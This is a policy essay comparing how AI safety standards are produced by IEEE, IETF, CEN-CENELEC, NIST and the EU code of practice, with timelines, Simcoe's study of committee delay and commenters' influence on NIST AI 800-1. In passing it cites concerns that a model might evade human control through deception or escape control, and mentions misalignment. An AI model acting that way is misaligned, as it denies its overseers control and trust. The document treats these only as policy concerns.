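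Her argument is strong against an indefinite pause but weaker against a short delay, since even a few months could give engineers time to prepare. The NSA's proposed role is harder to accept because, after Dual_EC_DRBG, other countries have reason to doubt that an agency that also breaks codes would promptly pass on every weakness. It might be better to tell a small group of independent cryptographers from several countries about the attack, including maintainers of the affected standards, and set a publication date. The group could begin work on a replacement while the attack was still secret, and the open committee could examine the replacement in full before voting on it.

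## How long agreement takes

An open committee needs time to examine a text and answer objections. IEEE's rules set minimum times for the formal stages, but the working group decides how long to spend drafting and answering comments, which usually takes much longer.

### The stages of an IEEE project

| Stage | Time under IEEE's rules |
|---|---|
| Meetings before the project authorization request (PAR) | Up to 6 months, or 12 with an extension |
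| Submitting the PAR | At least 40 days before the Standards Board meets |
| Drafting | No minimum |
| Inviting voters | At least 15 days |
| First ballot | At least 30 days |
| Public review | 60 days, starting with the first ballot |
| Each recirculation | At least 10 days |
| Submitting the finished draft | At least 40 days before the Standards Board meets |

If a group had its text ready when it applied and needed only one recirculation, the minimum times would add up to 165 days, or about five and a half months. Waiting for the board's quarterly meetings would probably extend this to about seven months, well under the four years that IEEE allows.

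Under IEEE SA's rules, the board can extend a project beyond four years, by one or more years at a time, but it may withdraw a project if the committee lets the deadline pass without requesting an extension. The group must also invite voters again if the first ballot does not open within six months after the invitation closes.

AI projects have progressed at very different speeds.

| Document | Main dates |
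|---|---|
| IEEE 2863, on how organisations govern AI | Approved in 2026 |
| IEEE P7009, on fail-safe design | PAR dated July 2017, still open in April 2024 |
| IEEE P3395, on safeguards for AI models | Authorized in September 2023, still in draft in October 2026 |
| IEEE P3462, on child safety in generative models | Authorized in March 2024, at final review in September 2026 |
| EN 18286, on quality management for the EU's AI Act | Requested in May 2023, adopted in July 2026 |
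| EN 18228, on AI risk management for the same law | Begun in April 2024, draft issued for comment in May 2026 |

The P3462 working group took about 18 months to produce a draft it was willing to send to ballot, and the draft took another year to reach final review. The formal stages of that year require only about four months, so even a project whose aim hardly anyone disputes can take much longer than the minimum.

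### What slowed the internet's committees

The best evidence on why committees are slow comes from the IETF, the internet standards body. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) studied 2,601 proposals submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. During those years the IETF changed from a mostly academic and government forum into one where companies had a lot of money at stake.

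Simcoe, an economist, measured commercial interest as the share of email domains on a working group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net during the year before someone submitted a proposal. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He measured delay as the number of days between a proposal's first and last versions.

Commercially important standards may also be technically harder, which could itself slow agreement. To account for this, Simcoe used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a control group. These go through the same publication process, but the IETF does not endorse them as standards, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial interest slowed standards but not these documents, conflict would be a better explanation than technical difficulty.

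He found that each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. The average standard took 774 days.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the estimate fell to 5.4 days per point. When he corrected for the possibility that authors moved controversial proposals off the standards track, it rose to 12.3 days, but with a wide margin of error. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also seemed to take about five months longer, perhaps because those authors had less to trade with companies. That result was not statistically significant within working groups.

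Some of the delay may have been worthwhile. In Simcoe's model of a committee, members sponsor rival designs that improve over time, so waiting can produce a better standard. The committee waits too long only if members benefit privately when their own design wins and cannot easily compensate the losers. Simcoe did not try to measure whether the delays left users better or worse off.

#### Does this apply to AI safety?

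The IETF standards let products work together, so most companies wanted some standard even if they disagreed about which one. A developer that dislikes a costly safety test may prefer no standard at all, and would then benefit from delay. Simcoe's figures could therefore understate how long agreement on AI safety standards takes.

AI safety committees also have winners and losers of the kind Simcoe describes, since a standard may match one company's internal policy better than its competitors'. The European dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 was partly about this, and it delayed the work by more than a year. Simcoe suggests that his argument extends to certification programmes and codes of conduct, but adds that the main problem there might be getting companies to comply afterwards.

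Multiplying an AI committee's industry share by 7.8 days would be a mistake, because the figure comes from another kind of standard, written more than twenty years ago under different rules. The finding that probably applies best to AI is that conflict was greatest where innovation was fastest. The effect was strong for applications and weak for the basic protocols that engineers had settled before the internet became commercial.

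### Europe's late standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. It wanted them by April 2025. The EU did not publish the final Act until July 2024, so their joint committee, JTC 21, spent the first 14 months working towards a law that could still change.

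*EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported in April 2025 that work on the standards was behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026. In June the Commission updated its request and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to start applying. Even if JTC 21 had met the new deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

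#### The measures of autumn 2025

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards decided on 30 September to postpone new AI proposals unconnected to the Commission's request, according to ETUC. After a meeting in Copenhagen, ETUC reported that JTC 21 had also adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments.

The boards went further in mid-October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two exceptional measures:

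- A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments.
- If national bodies supported a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual second vote. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

The argument against the first measure is that consumer representatives would see a nearly finished draft instead of being able to argue over each clause in a working group. Limiting the group to active experts also increases large companies' advantage.

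The second measure departs further from consensus. An objector might still get an answer, but only after the standard had come into use. If the Commission had cited it by then, companies could rely on the disputed clause to show that they complied with the law. The measure could also backfire. A national body that mostly likes a draft would normally vote yes and send comments, but it has more reason to vote no if it expects nobody to act on those comments until the next edition.

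CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that the working groups would still see each draft, and that anyone could still take part in the enquiry. They had consulted the organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. National bodies also kept their vote at the enquiry, so the small group could not impose a text that most of them opposed. These safeguards are real, but they do less for a lone objector with a good point than for a majority.

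#### What is finished

By late October 2026, EN 18286 was the only requested standard with legal effect. It covers the quality management system that the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

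The European Commission used the three months between those dates to check the standard. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before citing it in the Official Journal. EN 18286 took three years and five months from request to legal effect.

JTC 21 has finished other documents, but they do not fill the gap. According to Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, it has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. The published ones include technical reports on data quality and environmental sustainability, and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

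The standard that matters most for safety is probably EN 18228, on risk management. The draft requires a company to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. *AI Risk Management* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists April 2024 as the start of work and 11 November 2026 as the deadline for Germans to comment on the draft. That deadline left seven weeks to meet the boards' target of having the delayed standards ready by the end of the year. Another draft, on logging what an AI system does, also reached the enquiry stage in 2026.

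EN 18286 finished first even though it was the subject of the long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, so conflict does not fully explain which standards came last. It may have helped that quality management was a familiar subject and that JTC 21 had an international text to work from, though it had to change much of that text.

Work on standards has not begun for the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested them. The Commission instead points companies to a code of practice, but companies that follow it are not presumed to comply with the Act.

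#### The law waits for the standards

In July 2026 the EU amended the law to delay its rules for high-risk AI, giving the missing standards as one reason. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the original August 2026 date.

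The postponement spared companies from complying with broad legal requirements without agreed technical methods. But a person whom a hiring system rejected unfairly would wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

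If late standards lead to late laws, a company that wants to avoid the law has a reason to slow the standards down. The EU made this more tempting in this episode, whether or not any company delayed the standards on purpose.

### How quickly does an AI standard go out of date?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

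If that rate continued, time horizons would nearly triple during the minimum 165 days of waiting in an IEEE project. Over the full four years, they would double about 13 times, a factor of roughly 10,000. The second figure is not a forecast, but it shows how little a working group can assume about the models that will exist when it finishes.

However, a standard does not become 10,000 times more out of date. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and many clauses in a safety standard do not depend on how well a model performs them. For example, "The developer shall record who approved each release" would make as much sense for a model with a one-month time horizon as for one with a one-hour time horizon.

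Clauses that depend on capability become outdated much faster. A rule that required outside testing for "each model that can write and run its own code" might have applied to a few advanced models when a committee began drafting and to nearly every new model by the time it finished. A test can also become too easy. If every model passes, complying with the clause still costs money, but the test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones.

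Other clauses can become inadequate even if time horizons stay the same. A researcher might publish a simple trick that defeats a required safeguard, which would make the clause out of date the same day. Companies might also start using an old model in a new way, such as giving it access to customers' bank accounts. METR's figure is therefore a good reason to expect trouble with fixed thresholds and named tests, but a committee cannot use it to predict how many months a whole standard will last.

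IEEE standards normally last ten years, although a committee can amend or revise them sooner. Ten years is far too long to leave a list of attacks unchanged, though it is reasonable for a list of who must sign what.

### Faster routes

| Route | How it saves time | Scrutiny it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-track adoption | A finished document from elsewhere goes almost straight to a vote | Detailed drafting by the body that adopts it |
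| Workshop agreement | The participants approve the text themselves | The vote of national bodies |
| Technical report | The text informs readers without setting requirements | Often a less demanding vote |
| Frequent revision | Difficult questions wait for the next edition | An answer to some objections before publication |

Fast-track adoption works best when the original body had similar aims and a fair process. IEEE can adopt another organisation's document unchanged. The project still needs a PAR and a ballot, but IEEE tells voters it intends no changes and passes their comments to the original developer. However, a text written for one purpose may not suit another. JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, but the result would not have suited the Act.

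Workshop agreements can take months instead of years because only the people who chose to attend have to agree. They work well for a narrow technical question on which a few organisations have most of the experience, such as a common format for reporting AI incidents. They are poorly suited to a disputed safety threshold, because the opponents may not have taken part. In Europe they also cannot give a presumption of conformity.

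A technical report lets a committee publish what it knows while people still disagree about what to require. The IETF's experimental documents serve a similar purpose. Simcoe mentions one that proposed a way to manage internet congestion, and its supporters later resubmitted the ideas as a standard. But this may save less time than it seems, because the IETF's informational and experimental documents took 595 days on average, only about six months less than its standards. Much of the time seems to go into writing and checking a document, whatever its status.

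Drafting took 18 of P3462's 30 months, so it is a good place to look for ways to save time. NIST has tried to shorten it by giving committees a "zero draft" to start from. This need not reduce scrutiny, as long as the committee feels free to rewrite the text.

Frequent revision fits a fast-moving subject better than the other routes do, but each new edition needs its own round of approval. In Europe the Commission would also have to review each one before citing it. Companies would have to keep up with the changes, which is harder for a small firm than for one with a compliance department. A trial-use standard at least sets a date by which the committee must decide what comes next.

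### Standardise now or wait?

Simcoe's results support starting work on standards before companies have built products around a technology. It is too late to do that for chatbots, but there may still be time for newer uses, such as large teams of AI agents that belong to different companies and have to deal with one another.

Waiting has drawbacks even if nobody's position hardens. Developers keep releasing models and have to choose their own safeguards in the meantime, and even a mediocre common method would let outsiders compare them. Using a standard also reveals faults that a committee would miss. The first edition of a standard on incident reports might ask for the wrong information, but the committee would learn from a year of bad reports which questions to change.

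NIST warned in 2024 that standards written ahead of the science could be counterproductive. A weak test can do more harm than no test if it reassures customers or gives a company legal protection. It may also be hard to replace, because companies that have paid to pass it will not want to pay again for a better one. In Simcoe's model, a committee can be right to wait for a better design.

The best approach is probably to update some parts of a standard more often than others. Committees have enough experience to settle definitions, record-keeping and responsibility for decisions now, and those clauses should last. Tests and capability thresholds could go in a separate document that a smaller group updates every few months, under rules the full committee has approved. That would give the smaller group a lot of power, so the committee would need to decide in advance who belongs to the group,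 how outsiders can object, and when a change is large enough to need a full ballot.

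## How a government agency writes risk guidance

An agency that writes voluntary guidance doesn't have to hold a ballot, so it can publish a draft much sooner than most standards committees. NIST AI 800-1, the US guidance on the misuse of powerful AI models, reached its second public draft less than 15 months after the president ordered the work. Almost two years after that draft, NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

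### From an executive order to a second draft

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required the Commerce Department to write guidelines for red-teaming AI models and managing their risks within 270 days. NIST, which is part of the department, released a first draft on the last day, 26 July 2024.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), is mainly for the companies that develop such models. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a large, general-purpose model that is, or could easily become, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The draft covers deliberate misuse but not accidents, so it offers little guidance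 on a model that escapes control without anyone intending it.

The public had 45 days to comment, until 9 September 2024. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. These periods are not much shorter than IEEE's 60-day public review. The agency saved time mainly because its own staff wrote the text and it didn't have to win a vote on it.

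### What changed between the drafts

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is much longer than the first, which had 19 pages before its endnotes. The second draft's last appendix starts on page 47. Much of the new material is practical, including a guide to ways of measuring misuse risk and separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks.

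| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies and groups | Mentioned briefly as outside the main focus | A new section with advice for eight groups, such as cloud providers and app stores |
| Unacceptable risk | Set a threshold for each kind of misuse | Match expected capabilities to suitable safeguards |
| Release | Release only where misuse risk is adequately managed | Choose a release strategy based on the assessed risk |
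| Last resort | Change the plan, "or else not develop the model at all" | Change the plan, and delay development if necessary |
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Consider independence along with expertise and other factors |
| Accountability | Give information to independent people who can publicly disclose failings | Share information with other companies and groups, as appropriate |
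| Accidents | Excluded | Still excluded |

The second draft also treats open models differently. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which are the numbers learned in training. The institute marked its objective on preventing unauthorized access as "if necessary", which makes sense because nobody needs to steal a model they can download freely. It suggested that developers offer a model through an online service before releasing the weights, and gave advice to the platforms that host open models. It kept its warning that a developer has few ways to withdraw a model once the weights are widely available.

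Several of the changes made the advice less strict. A developer following the first draft would have written down in advance how much risk was too much, and outsiders could have compared that limit with its later decisions. The second draft still refers to a company's "risk tolerances", but no longer has a separate practice of setting thresholds. It still advises a company to halt development if the model must be kept secret and is too likely to be stolen.

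NIST's announcement lists five main improvements but does not mention the softer wording. Readers had to compare the two drafts to find it. An IEEE recirculation would have shown voters each substantive change.

### What the commenters wanted

#### Sharing the work with others

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business federation, complained that the first draft put "unrealistic responsibilities" on developers and ignored everyone else who adapts or uses a model. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which has nearly 400 member companies, made the same point. It argued that the risk of misuse depends heavily on who uses a model and how, which the original developer may not know.

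The institute responded by adding a section on the supply chain. The request was probably easy to grant, because people who wanted strong safeguards also liked the idea. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from a group that campaigned for AI safety laws, welcomed the change. But spreading responsibility can leave a problem unaddressed if each company assumes that another is dealing with it. The section lists steps each group can take but doesn't specify who must act when two of them could.

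#### Comparing a model with what already exists

Both business groups also wanted the institute to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. So did four researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024). They argued that a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons should compare it with search engines and Wikipedia. Otherwise, a developer might restrict a model for repeating facts that are easy to find.

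The institute wrote marginal risk into the scope of the second draft. The comments' influence is hard to judge, because another Commerce Department agency had recommended the same approach in July 2024, and the institute had already asked developers in the first draft to compare a model with other available tools.

The approach is sensible for a single release but can miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. After ten releases, the attack would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Developers could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023.

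#### Using existing standards

The Chamber objected that the first draft did not use "consensus industry standards", and named four documents it thought NIST should have used. NIST had written three of them, including the AI Risk Management Framework, and had already said in the first draft that it was building on that framework. Only the fourth, ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, came from a standards body.

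The second draft refers developers to more of NIST's publications, and to "applicable international or industry standards" for security. Its objectives and practices do not mention ISO 31000. The Chamber's request was reasonable, because a company that already follows ISO 31000 would want to know how the new advice fits with it. But ISO 31000 applies to any kind of risk, so a developer could not have learned from it how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

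#### Admitting what nobody can do yet

SIIA asked the institute to label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance existed on how to carry it out. The first draft had defined every objective as "an aspirational outcome". The second draft calls each one "a target outcome", which seems the opposite of what SIIA wanted. However, the institute added a note that some objectives may be "difficult to fully achieve based on the state of the science".

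So SIIA got a general warning instead of a label on each practice. Labels would have been more useful. A developer who failed to carry out a practice could have told whether the company was careless or nobody yet knew how to do it, and researchers could have seen where to concentrate. But companies might treat an "aspirational" label as permission to ignore the practice.

#### Accidents, thresholds and secrecy

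The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, wanted much stricter advice. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) accepted the focus on misuse but called for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. MIRI also wanted outsiders to review developers' risk thresholds, and wanted those thresholds to include specific numbers.

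The institute kept accidents out of the second draft's scope, although the draft's biological appendix suggests considering unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. MIRI had asked for separate guidance on accidents later, so leaving them out was not quite a refusal of its request. On thresholds, the institute moved away from MIRI's position by dropping the practice that outsiders would have reviewed.

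MIRI and the business groups disagreed about whether companies should publish their risk documents. MIRI wanted publication by default, with checks for dangerous details. The Chamber wanted NIST to say clearly that it was not asking for publication, and SIIA warned that detailed disclosures could guide attackers. The second draft describes the documents as examples for internal records or for sharing, and lets companies show sensitive details only to national security authorities. That is closer to the Chamber's position, but the institute still recommended regular public reports on how companies manage misuse.

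#### Partial successes

The Princeton researchers also wanted developers to test AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions on their own, and to help defend the places where attacks would happen, such as social media platforms and critical software. The second draft's guide to measurement includes tests in which a model works alone on a computer, and the draft's list of suggested safeguards now includes working with cybersecurity professionals to fix weaknesses.

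IAPS, an AI policy think tank, proposed reorganising the first draft's seven objectives to follow a model's life from before training to after an incident. AISI kept the objectives in the same order but added a diagram that matches them to stages of a model's life. The Center for Data Innovation warned in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that misuse could spread through networks of AI systems, but none of the seven objectives in the second draft addresses this risk.

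The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy saw several changes that matched its earlier feedback. Both may be right, but commenters have a reason to exaggerate their influence, and many asked for similar things. NIST did not publicly explain which comments led to which changes.

### No vote and no right to an answer

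The institute could have left out accidents even if 60 of 70 commenters had asked it to cover them, and it could have made a major change because one commenter had a good argument. In this respect, an agency is closer to an IETF chair than to an IEEE committee, but it doesn't have the IETF's duty to address each objection or its technical appeals process.

US law seems to give commenters on voluntary guidance few rights. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must usually invite comments before it issues a binding regulation, and courts expect it to answer the significant ones. The Act generally exempts nonbinding guidance, so NIST apparently had no general duty to request comments on AI 800-1 or to answer them. In its notice on the second draft, reprinted by FR Tracker, NIST said it might not consider late comments. A commenter who disliked the resulting guidance would also find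 it hard to challenge in court, because it creates no legal obligation.

NIST has no balance requirement either. If 50 trade associations and two consumer groups wrote to the agency, it would not have to find more consumer groups or limit the associations' influence. It could give the consumer groups more weight, but outsiders would have no rule for judging whether it had done so fairly.

Commenting is easy because it requires no membership or national delegation. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit based in Oxford, could write directly to NIST, the American agency. They mention in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that they had already sent NIST comments on two other subjects that year. An organisation with policy staff can respond to every consultation, while a hospital or a small charity may not hear about one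 until it has closed.

NIST's process is also more open than an IEEE ballot in one way, because outsiders can compare commenters' requests with the next draft. NIST warned commenters that it could release their letters under the Freedom of Information Act, and many commenters published their own. Outsiders apparently cannot make the same comparison with ballot comments on IEEE's AI standards. But an IEEE objector receives a written reason for a rejection, while most people who write to NIST have to infer the reason from the new text.

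People who commented on the second draft have no new text to examine. They include biosecurity experts, in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), which works on civil liberties. Any serious mistake they found in the January draft is still there, and developers could copy it.

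How much this matters depends on how people use the guidance. SIIA pointed out that lawmakers had begun to write NIST's voluntary guidance into law, citing Colorado's AI law. A practice that no company could vote on, and that NIST never had to defend in writing, could then become a legal duty. NIST therefore has good reason to publish a short answer to each major objection. There were only about 70 responses, so this would take its staff weeks rather than years.

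### What an agency can learn in private

IEEE SA's board and review committees refuse confidential material, but a government agency can receive it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted in its biological appendix that government bodies have sensitive information that private companies lack about attackers, past incidents and emerging threats. A developer may know that its model can answer a difficult laboratory question, but not whether any real group is looking for that answer.

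The institute's successor, CAISI, has a mandate to develop tests and evaluate models with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Its staff can discuss a classified report, use it to design a better test, and publish advice that leaves the report out. For example, the second draft describes three general types of non-government attacker, from an organised violent group to a lone person with little expertise. A committee could write similar descriptions but could not check them against classified intelligence.

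An agency can also examine models that the public has not seen. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Companies can share more with an agency than with an open committee that includes their competitors, partly because the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from disclosure. The act also exempts properly classified information.

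This access lets an agency test whether its advice works. If it recommends a certain kind of red-teaming, its staff can try that method on an advanced model and see what it misses. NIST has not identified any change in the second draft that resulted from such tests, so this remains an advantage in principle.

Readers outside the government have to take what the agency learns this way on trust. They have some reason for caution, since NIST once published Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number method promoted by the NSA. The agreements with companies are also voluntary, so the agency depends on the companies' goodwill for access and may hesitate to publish advice they strongly dislike.

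### What a change of government can do

The institute released its second draft five days before Donald Trump became president again. On his first day in office, he rescinded the executive order behind the draft, according to a report by The Verge quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST kept the consultation open until March. The draft also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which only Congress can repeal, so NIST still had a legal basis for the work.

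On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, MeriTalk reported. He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's guidance on misuse was voluntary and unfinished, so it had not legally limited anyone. FedScoop wrote that the renamed body's primary role looked "more or less the same", since it would continue to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses. But its new mandate also included protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which could conflict with giving those companies unwelcome advice.

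NIST also ran a consortium of outside organisations that worked on AI safety. SIIA had wanted the institute to consult the consortium before finishing AI 800-1. In 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it new goals that included innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026). The consortium's six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation.

The status of AI 800-1 is unclear. Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists both consultations but no adoption. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guide as still active as of August 2025. NIST does not seem to have announced that it withdrew or replaced the draft. Developers can still read it, but they can't tell whether the government endorses it.

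The election may not fully explain this. The second draft raised difficult questions about biology and cyberattacks, and NIST might have needed another draft under any president. The government has also continued to work on misuse. On 24 November 2026, NIST invited comments on a new draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, and the second draft of AI 800-1 had described uplift studies in an appendix. The public has 90 days to comment on the new document, twice as long as it had in 2024.

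The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. NIST retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*, though the page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework. The new notice refers to CAISI as "CAISSI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies were still using "AI".

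The change is awkward for technical guidance because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. A developer who sees "SI-driven uplift" could reasonably think the advice doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot. ISO and IEC could not have changed the term in their terminology standard so quickly, because national bodies would have had to vote on the change.

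The democratic case for political control is that advice about weapons and national security involves judgments about how much risk the public should accept, and voters can replace a government but not an IEEE working group. But political control also gives companies a reason to be careful about building long-term procedures around an agency's draft. Politics affects standards committees too, as the restrictions on Huawei showed, but an American election does not end an IEEE project or change its scope.

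## Arrangements between a committee and an agency

An agency can change course after an election, and a committee can take years to agree. Several newer arrangements are meant to avoid both problems by dividing the work among governments, companies and outside experts.

| Arrangement | Who drafts | Who can object | Who decides | Who sees sensitive information | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
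| NIST's zero drafts | NIST staff | Anyone, through public comments | NIST, then a standards body | No confidential route, since comments are public | One full draft and one outline |
| EU code of practice | Independent chairs | Registered participants | The chairs, subject to EU approval | The EU's AI Office | Final code in July 2025 |
| White House talks on new models | The administration and AI companies | The parties to the talks | The same parties | The government, if companies give it early access | A general accord, but apparently no release standards |
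| Proposed industry body | Three AI companies | No procedure announced | Not announced | Probably the body's own testers | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |

### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST started a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are thorough preliminary texts that standards bodies can use to begin new projects. People had repeatedly told NIST that AI standards need to come faster and need expertise that standards committees often lack. Fixing both problems at once is hard because more participants usually means more comments to answer.

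For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it. It then submits the text to a standards body, which can change it before voting. Anyone can comment by email or offer to host a listening session, which is much easier than joining a committee such as JTC 21.

NIST offered four topics and took up two, according to Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*.

| Topic | Progress |
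|---|---|
| Public documentation of AI models and datasets | Outline in September 2025, full draft in July 2026, comments until 16 September 2026 |
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Outline only |
| Terminology and system designs | Not taken up in the pilot |
| Technical measures against the risks of synthetic content | Not taken up in the pilot |

NIST's earlier outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), had "standard" in its title. The full draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), lists information that a developer "should" or "could" publish about a model or dataset. That wording makes it closer to a recommended practice or a guide, though a committee that adopted it could still turn some items into requirements.

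NIST plans to give the final text to a standards body, according to *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), a notice from ANSI, which coordinates American standards. NIST does not appear to have handed over either text yet. The first full draft took 16 months from the start of the project, almost as long as the P3462 group spent drafting its document on child safety, though NIST also had to choose topics and try out a new process. A standards body would still need time for its own stages, which take at least five and a half months at IEEE, so it is too early to say that zero drafts save time.

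Under the project, someone who fails to persuade NIST can raise the objection again in the standards body, this time with a right to an answer. However, NIST's wording will have an advantage there, because an IEEE group that can't agree on a change keeps the existing text. A sentence that few members like could survive because they disagree about how to replace it.

The two topics also leave out the hardest safety questions. Under NIST's scope for the testing document, each organisation would define its own requirements and objectives, and the document would not focus on particular test methods, so two companies could both follow it while testing for different dangers. NIST adds all comments to the public record, so a biologist who had seen a model give a dangerous answer could not safely submit that answer as evidence.

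### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act began to impose duties on providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2025. No harmonised standards for these models existed, so the Act provided for a code of practice that companies could use in the meantime.

The European Commission's AI Office organised the work but left the drafting to 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics. Nearly 1,000 people joined the first plenary in September 2024, and the Commission later counted more than 1,000 stakeholders who had contributed. These participants could comment but not vote, and the chairs decided what went into each draft.

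The chairs issued drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May, and the final code appeared on 10 July, a little over nine months after the first plenary. EN 18286, the first European standard for the Act, took more than four times as long to go from request to legal effect. The chairs saved time because the code did not need approval in a ballot of national bodies.

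Participants argued about access throughout. The Commission arranged separate workshops for model providers, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that these gave large technology companies a privileged position. When meetings are separate, other participants cannot answer arguments they haven't heard. At IEEE, a company that wanted a clause changed during the ballot would have to give its reasons in a comment that the other voters could read.

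Critics also accused the chairs of diluting the text. In the third draft, the chairs moved large-scale discrimination from the risks developers had to assess to a list of risks they could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this narrowed the law. The final code tells developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for serious risks, but it does not include discrimination among the four risks they must always assess in full.

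Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. More than 20 companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

Companies could refuse to sign the code, which gave them some influence that other participants lacked. The code would have been of little use if too few developers had signed, so the chairs had a reason to keep them willing to sign. A consumer group that disliked the final text could only criticise it, because there was no appeals panel. However, the Commission and the member states' representatives had to judge whether the code was adequate, and both approved it.

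The code handles sensitive information better than most committees can. The chairs could debate the rules with a thousand people because the rules contain no dangerous details. Signatories later send their detailed risk reports to the AI Office, and can remove sensitive material from any version they publish. Outsiders therefore have to trust the AI Office to notice a weak report.

### The White House talks on new models

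In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models before wider release. According to Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, the order did not make this mandatory, and an earlier draft had allowed a much longer review. Stan attributes the order's delay to months of infighting within the administration.

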